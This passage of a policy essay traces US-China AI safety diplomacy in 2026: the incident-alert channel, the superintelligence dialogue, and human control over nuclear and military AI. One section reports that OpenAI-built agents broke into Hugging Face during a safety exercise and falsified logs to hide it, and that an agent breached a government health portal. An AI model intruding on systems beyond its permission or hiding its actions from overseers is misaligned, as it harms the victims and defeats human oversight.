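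Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the newspaper two explanations. He said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also said they were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match people at any intellectual task, so losing control of it seemed abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese were so uninterested. He thinks China is behind because its laboratories lack computing power, not because it chose a different goal.

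If suspicion was the main obstacle, new talks would probably fail for as long as Washington restricted chips, but if the problem was that the danger seemed abstract, a frightening demonstration could revive the talks.

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Sullivan then urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but found them not particularly interested. He saw no change until spring 2026.

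### Mythos and the Beijing summit

When Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, banks and other companies rushed to repair the software flaws it exposed, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists might use the model to disrupt the financial system, and the US Treasury worked with the country's 11 largest banks on repairs. Treasury Secretary Bessent was therefore dealing with the effects of Mythos while negotiating with China on trade.

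American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel. Remler said the model had impressed many Chinese engineers "to the point of despair", because they doubted they could catch up.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. During the visit, Bessent said that "the two AI superpowers are gonna start talking", as Avcioglu (2026) reported in *US can hold AI talks with China*. Bessent said they would write a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results of the visit covers aircraft orders, beef exports and two new economic boards, but doesn't mention AI.

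Sheehan wrote in July that the two countries had agreed after the summit to set up an official dialogue. Mythos had given Washington a new fear, but Washington still worried about China getting ahead. Bessent had by then called this America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

### Agents in other people's systems

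In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They did so during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity, according to VOA. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Neither incident involved China, but a future one could. A Chinese official who found an American AI agent copying files from a ministry would have no quick way to tell an accident from an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not attacked on purpose.

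After these break-ins, the American proposals changed. In May, Bessent had wanted to keep models away from criminals. By 16 September, he was open to discussing "shared risks" more generally, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Four days later, in New York, he proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, describes the meeting, held at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Bessent called the proposed alert system a channel for communication and did not present it as a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad", but Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

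China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva. The trade consultations, then in their eighth round, gave the two sides a working forum, but they also meant that officials who mainly handled tariffs were negotiating about software escaping human control.

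### What the two governments wrote

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. AI is the seventh of eight items on the Chinese list, which appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the Chinese wording and that of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit.

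| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Their purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel | Agreement to set one up for "SI incidents" | Agreement to set one up for "AI incidents" |

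The texts are so similar that officials probably negotiated most of the wording together. The clearest difference is the name of the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but the Chinese list still calls the technology AI.

Neither government promised to test a model, report a particular kind of event or do anything after receiving a warning. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The Straits Times reported that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

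### From New York to Shenzhen

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and told his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries. A spying scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia and new American limits on renting chips abroad then threatened to overshadow the Shenzhen summit, but Trump and Xi still discussed AI there on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times (2026).

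Trump gave a broader but vaguer account. He announced "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. He also said he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement.

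It is unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published the week after the summit, mentions neither an expert session nor a working incident channel. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised session. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

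### How a warning would work

An AI company can take days to notice that its own agents have attacked another organization. According to OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find that its agents had probably carried it out until 20 July. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and started copying files from a Chinese hospital, a similar delay might give Beijing a week to draw its own conclusions.

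The company must then tell its government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. China already has such a system. In the United States, companies report incidents to the state of California under its law, so Washington might learn of one only if the company chose to tell it or California passed on the report.

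Officials must next decide whether the incident is serious enough to mention. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The American government would call when the agent got in if it used Triolo's threshold, but might wait until patients were in danger if it used Chan's. A lower threshold gives earlier warning but produces more calls and reveals more about each side's failures.

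The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count too. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has little reason to announce its own deliberate attack, so the channel is better suited to accidents and to attacks by criminals. But a government could attack on purpose and call it an accident, so one that reports an accident might have to share logs or explain how to shut the agent down before the other side believes it. Doing so could reveal how the model works or how its developer guards it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods depends on how well the two sides protect such information.

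An emergency line also needs someone to answer it. Sisson thinks an incident that affected nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Triolo suggests that technical staff handle the work, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. CAISI could do this in the United States, but CnAISDA, its nearest Chinese counterpart, does no testing itself. The line is useless if one side refuses to pick up. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister and Beijing declined.

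If the two governments settle these details, each could expect a warning from the other and protest if none came. That would be a shared norm, but a narrow one that covers reporting accidents and not preventing them. Until they agree on what counts as an incident, neither can easily accuse the other of failing to report one.

### Why 2026 and not 2024?

A shared shock best explains the timing of the talks. Washington became interested within weeks of Mythos, and its proposals followed events, addressing criminals with powerful models in May and agents that acted without permission in September. Disputes over chips had dominated the Geneva talks but did not stop the two sides from agreeing in 2026, which suggests that the earlier talks failed partly because the danger seemed abstract.

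Mythos better explains why the Trump administration changed its mind than where the idea of a channel came from, since Xi seems to have wanted one in 2023. The agent incidents do not by themselves explain Xi's continued interest, because none of the publicised victims was Chinese.

The spread of AI contributed less directly. China had reason to fear a model like Mythos even without having one, because the software in Chinese banks and ministries has the same kinds of flaws as the software in American ones. But the prospect of further spread gave Washington a reason to involve Beijing. If Chinese developers published models with similar abilities, criminals could download them. Restrictions on American models would not help with that, so a protocol against non-state actors made little sense without China.

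Domestic politics also mattered. In the weeks before the September summit, prominent figures in American technology and politics called for stricter regulation, and Bessent needed to protect banks. Both leaders also wanted a state visit to produce results, and a dialogue was easy to announce.

The AI agreement was part of a bargain in the sense that it came in a package with tariff cuts on 30 billion dollars of goods. But there is little sign that China traded safety promises for chips. Greer said the New York talks excluded chip controls, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI three days after Washington tightened those controls. If he had agreed to the dialogue in return for more chips, that would have been a good time to withdraw.

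### Did China have to be close behind?

American officials attributed the talks to their country's lead in AI. Bessent said in May that the two countries could discuss AI "because we are in the lead", and doubted that the same discussions would happen if China were that far ahead. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. The officials' explanation is almost the opposite of what we would expect if rivals took each other's fears seriously only when they were nearly level. In that case, the talks should have followed a period in which China caught up.

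The order of events supports this explanation, though it flatters the people who offer it. Trump called DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 a wake-up call for American industry, but his administration showed little interest in the dialogue for more than a year. It changed course after Mythos, an American model that widened the lead over China. China's average lag since 2023 also doesn't suggest that it had caught up before the talks.

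Leaders' beliefs about the gap between American and Chinese AI may have mattered more than its actual size. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump said in September that the United States led by at least a year. Most measured lags are shorter. A president who thought China was a month behind might have seen the same dialogue as a way for Beijing to overtake the United States.

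China had to be a serious AI power for the talks to happen. A country without advanced models could still be the victim of an incident, but it would have few of its own to report and could not publish model weights that helped foreign criminals. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this belief makes cooperation harder. China's position some months behind the United States may have both given Washington a reason to talk and limited what either side would promise.

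### What the scientists had already agreed

Scientists from the two countries recognised some of these dangers before their governments did. The International Dialogues on AI Safety issued their Beijing red lines in March 2024, two months before Chinese officials in Geneva treated loss of control as a theoretical concern. That September the same forum met in Venice and called on governments to cooperate on incident reporting and emergency plans, two years before Bessent made his proposal in New York.

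Haas's theory of expert influence fits this delay fairly well. Experts had suggestions ready, and governments became more interested after a shock. But there is no public evidence that officials got the idea for the incident channel from the scientists' statements, and Xi and Biden's officials had discussed an emergency line before the Venice meeting.

Sheehan would use unofficial meetings for less sensitive subjects and leave the rest to governments. Unofficial participants can discuss their own country's weaknesses without committing anyone to a policy. They could, for instance, compare which of a dozen hypothetical incidents each side would report. Officials would then have specific cases to discuss when negotiating what counts as an "incident".

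### How much more is possible?

Under Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel," each government would reduce risks for its own reasons, and dialogue would help both sides build safer systems and understand each other's precautions. Binding agreements would be a bonus. Sheehan wants the dialogue to create confidence in the other side's understanding of the risks, not in its intentions. Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a danger seriously, but he argues that a long discussion often reveals whether those officials have thought hard about it and worked on safeguards.

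By that standard, even the Geneva talks were useful, because the Americans learned how far-fetched Chinese officials found the idea of losing control of AI. The method works less well if the participants know little about what their countries' laboratories do, which is a risk when trade officials lead the talks.

McGuire thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most the relationship allows, but he sees the dialogue as a possible confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Chan also considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Such judgements can quickly become outdated. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, but by September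 the two governments had announced a dialogue.

*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argues for a larger agreement in which each side could check the other's promises, probably by tracking the use of computing power. Brundage and Werner think China will build very powerful AI whatever Washington does. Export controls slow China down, but ten times as much computing power gives much less than ten times the performance, so the United States can't rely forever on outspending China. If both countries will have dangerous systems, Americans have an interest in how carefully China runs its own.

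Brundage and Werner also recommend that Washington reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine the Communist Party's rule. Chinese leaders who feared this might cut corners on safety or even go to war. The race models support this advice, because in them the side that is behind has less reason to take risks if it minds losing less. Brundage and Werner also expected Trump's fondness for deals to create openings that others had missed, and the September agreement partly confirms this.

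Verification is the hardest part of their proposal. To prove how much computing power it was using, China would have to tell the United States where its chips were and what they were doing, while American officials were trying to cut off its chip supply. Washington would have to open its companies' data centres to similar checks.

The choice between Sheehan's approach and a larger agreement depends on why developers take risks. If they mostly underestimate the danger to their own country, better tests and frank discussions could make both sides safer without a treaty. If they understand the danger but fear that a careful developer will lose the race, each government would need proof that the other had slowed down too, and the incident channel can't provide it. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, and thinks the two countries will have to adapt quickly if it isn't.

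## Have rivals accepted the same limits on military AI?

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. USIP, an American institute that studies how to prevent wars, notes that China had never made such a statement before.

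The Lima promise covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country may still use AI to spot incoming missiles, choose targets or advise its leader. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A leader who trusted a similar report from an AI system could start a nuclear war by mistake without breaking the promise.

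Two months before Lima, China declined to endorse a Seoul summit document that contained a broader rule. Under that rule, humans would control every action critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, which would include producing the warnings and advice a leader receives.

### Why both sides could accept the nuclear statement

The promise required almost no change in US policy, because the United States had already adopted a similar rule for itself in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He wanted a simple principle to build on. Sullivan also distinguished reducing nuclear risk from arms control, which limits how many weapons a country has and where it puts them.

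That distinction probably made the statement easier for China to accept. Beijing has refused to negotiate limits on its arsenal, which is much smaller than the American one, and the statement required no limits, inspections or disclosures. Sullivan would not explain why China had changed its position since Seoul. One plausible reason is that the Communist Party insists on controlling its armed forces, and a machine that could launch missiles would weaken that control. Soviet leaders had a similar motive for putting coded locks on their weapons.

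The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, connects the statement to Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine. If responding to those threats was part of the purpose, Biden and Xi were also addressing Russia, which had not joined the statement.

States can keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons without any agreement. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed its leaders. Its designers later said they had considered making it fully automatic but left the final step to officers in a bunker. Rivals may therefore follow this rule for domestic reasons, and neither side needed the other's AI or advice to adopt it.

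Sullivan said in Lima that he had no assurances the next administration would honour the agreement. He later told the Los Angeles Times that the agreement was "a breaking of the seal" because it proved that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

The next agreement was broader but much less certain. Treasury Secretary Bessent described it on CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Earlier in the interview, he had said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. That earlier wording would also cover small operations, which the later wording would leave to machines.

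VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. The Chinese account, which Global Times took from the Xinhua news agency, described only a proposal by Xi that the two countries cooperate to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It did not mention military decisions, so a Chinese officer who read it would not learn of any new limit on operations.

TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* points out that the governments haven't said which operations are major, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance. Several practical questions follow:

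- Does shooting down one surveillance drone count as a major operation? It would be a small action, but it could start a crisis.
- Must a person approve each attack, or only the start of the operation?
- Does the rule cover cyberattacks, or ships' guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles?
- What may one side do if it believes the other has broken the rule?

A commander could order 500 drones to search an area and attack any tank they recognise. This would comply with Bessent's narrower version because a human launched the operation, even though software would choose every target. Both countries could keep that promise while building the weapons that most worry campaigners.

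### Declarations and summits

The United States had tried to spread its own rules more widely. In February 2023 it published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that join make a promise, which is not legally binding, to review the legality of new weapons, test them realistically, train their operators and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had joined by the end of 2024, many of them American allies, but China and Russia had not. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but American officials removed that sentence before other states joined in November 2023.

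The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, describes how the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, gradually withdrew their support. Both endorsed the first summit's document in The Hague in 2023. Only the United States endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, and neither endorsed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

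By late February, 40 of the 85 countries at A Coruña had endorsed the document. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later listed 45, including the nuclear powers Britain, France and Pakistan. Yet the document left out human control over nuclear weapons, although a commission set up by the earlier summits recommended a binding agreement on it. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that tension between the United States and Europe made some governments hesitant to sign. The fall in support may therefore reflect diplomatic relations more than governments' views of the technology.

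### How the three powers voted

Votes at the United Nations give a longer record. The UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* covers a committee vote in 2023, and its *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* covers the General Assembly's vote in 2024. Its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the results from December 2025. The numbers below are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

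| Effort | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Launched it | Did not join | Did not join |
| Summit in The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Summit in Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Summit in A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (164–5–8) | Did not oppose | Abstained | Against |
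| Autonomous weapons, 2024 (166–3–15) | Did not oppose | Did not oppose | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 (164–6–7) | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI in general, 2025 (167–5–5) | Against | Did not oppose | Against |
| AI in nuclear command systems, 2025 (118–9–44) | Against | Abstained | Against |

Russia's position hardly changed, but the American position moved towards it. A change of president explains the American shift better than the spread of AI does. The Trump administration took office between the 2024 and 2025 votes, and VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

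The nuclear vote doesn't necessarily contradict the Lima statement, even though one of the statement's two parties opposed the resolution on human control and the other abstained. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of entire command and communications systems, which covers far more than the decision to launch. France and Britain also voted against it, although they had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. RSIS thinks nuclear-armed states don't want anyone to set conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. The vote is weak evidence that any of them wants machines to launch weapons, but it shows that they won't let other countries define the rule. Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have accused the other of going back on the Lima statement.

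### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate rules on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. Its operator may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

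In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Before the convention's review conference that November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on rules. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that any one country could block the proposal because the convention works by consensus. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reported that Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits and that the United States did not support binding rules either.

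The conference instead gave government experts two years to develop an agreement. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may also recommend whether the agreement should be legally binding. None of the three powers blocked the conference's decision, but it doesn't restrict any weapon.

Since 2018, China has said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defines these weapons so narrowly that few real ones would qualify. For example, one of the features it lists is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. China can therefore support a ban in principle while continuing to build most kinds of autonomous weapon.

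In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an agreement. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm needs the support of a third of all states before others start to follow, and this vote far exceeded that. But the major military powers, whose weapons matter most, have not followed. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the objectors, as campaigners against land mines did in the 1990s. Such a treaty could also lose members. In 2025, several countries near Russia decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared an invasion by Russia, which had never joined.

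### Plans for faster warfare

American plans point towards greater use of autonomous military systems. On 30 September 2026, seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. Weeks (2026) reports in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* that the Pentagon intends to open the command by October 2027 but needs approval from Congress.

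Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that a preparatory project will move decisions and money closer to front-line units. Officers will test autonomous systems in exercises and, when possible, in combat, and then decide which to expand quickly. This doesn't break Bessent's version of the Shenzhen rule, because people can still order each operation. But a testing process that rewards speed gives developers a reason to remove steps that require a person's approval before a weapon acts.

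The Chinese military also seems to want faster decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the military has tried to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. This is one outside analyst's account, and Chinese plans are harder to examine than American ones. Liao warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

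When software proposes targets quickly, a human may still approve each one but have little time to check it. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that Israeli staff had spent about 20 seconds checking each of some targets an AI system had suggested in Gaza. The Israeli military disputed the account and said analysts examined targets independently. If the report is right, human approval of those targets provided little protection.

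When both sides compete on speed, each has a reason to shorten its checks because the other might. This resembles the pessimistic race models, except that caution delays a side by minutes instead of months.

### What spread in recent wars

Cheap drones have spread quickly between enemies. Russia used Iranian-designed attack drones against Ukraine and then built its own. The American military later fielded a cheap drone modelled on the same Iranian type. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Deen (2026) also mentions Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

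Many of these drones still have a human pilot or fly to coordinates that someone chose in advance. According to activists cited by Texas Public Radio, forces had used drones able to strike independently in some cases, but not widely. The software may not be reliable enough yet for wider use, so this doesn't prove restraint. Jamming also gives both sides in Ukraine a reason to want more autonomy, because a drone that can recognise its target can keep attacking after it loses radio contact with its pilot.

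The war between Russia and Ukraine is evidence against the idea that exposure to a danger produces shared limits. Both countries have suffered heavy losses from drones and know how quickly the other side copies an improvement, yet they have responded differently to proposed rules. Ukraine endorsed the A Coruña document and supported, or was at least open to, new rules in Geneva, while Russia obstructed the talks. Even Ukraine's support may partly reflect its reliance on European governments that favour such rules, and it did not stop Ukraine from developing drones as fast as it could.

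According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth drew a different lesson from the same war, concluding that armed forces need a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". In Nye's terms this is simple learning, because the Pentagon found a better way to fight without reconsidering its goals. There is little sign that restraint spread along with the weapons.

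### Why military limits are hard to check

Inspectors could count missiles during the Cold War because silos were large and took a long time to build. A weapon's autonomy, however, depends largely on software. Even if inspectors examined 1,000 drones and found that every one waited for a person's approval before attacking, engineers could remove that step overnight without changing how the drones looked.

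Outsiders can download or rent many civilian models and test them, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but they can't do this with a rival's targeting software. A government could share records to prove that a person had approved a strike, but the records would also reveal how it found the target, and the government could edit them first. Video of a missile strike doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the target. Anews notes that public information often can't establish how far humans were involved in an attack.

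Armed forces also behave differently in war than in peace. Commanders might require human approval for years, then drop the requirement on the first day of fighting, when it puts their forces at a disadvantage and inspectors have left. A civilian developer faces a similar temptation to drop safeguards before an important release, but outsiders can test the product afterwards.

### Steps that need no inspection

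Some promises are easy to check because the other side's sailors or radar would notice a breach. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed not to manoeuvre their ships dangerously near each other or simulate attacks, and each captain could see whether the other complied. In 2021 the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles at sea and in the air, which could, for example, require uncrewed ships to keep a minimum distance from crewed ones.

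In December 2016 Chinese sailors took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea and returned it five days later. Agreed rules of behaviour are more useful when a vehicle has no crew aboard to explain what it is doing.

Advance notice can also prevent mistakes. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have agreed to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching certain long-range missiles. Washington and Beijing could announce large drone-swarm exercises in advance, since the other's satellites would probably detect them anyway.

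Officers could also compare how they would respond to hypothetical accidents, such as an autonomous boat that fires on a foreign ship after losing contact with its base. Liao told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war. Each side could learn from such discussions which actions the other would mistake for an attack, though the discussions would not prove that either side follows its own rules.

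The two militaries can already discuss these measures through channels such as policy talks, meetings on safety at sea and contacts between regional commanders. These channels tend to fail when relations are worst. High-level military communications stopped in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and the leaders did not agree to restore them until November 2023.

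### Five tests for military rules

The Lima statement comes closest to a shared norm, but even that rule clearly passes only the first test.

| Test | Human control over nuclear use | Human involvement in major operations | Limits on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | Yes, for the United States and China | Only in Bessent's account | A common definition |
| Same written policy | Partly; a joint statement that binds nobody | No | No |
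| Same behaviour that outsiders can check | Probably the same, but outsiders can't check | Unknown | Unknown |
| Behaviour kept when costly | Untested | Untested | No agreed limit to keep |
| Mutual expectation | Little sign | No sign | No sign among the three powers |

Keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons could become riskier. A government that feared a sudden strike on its leaders might be tempted to automate retaliation, as the designers of Perimeter once considered. That temptation would grow as an enemy's AI got better at finding leaders and missiles. The spread of AI would then weaken a rule that states had followed without it.

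The rule on major operations could face its hardest test sooner, because a war over Taiwan would probably involve jamming and large numbers of drones. A commander who lost contact with the drones would have to either call off the attack or let the software continue it. Beijing could protest if the Americans let it continue, but China's own account of the Shenzhen meeting contains no rule it could cite.
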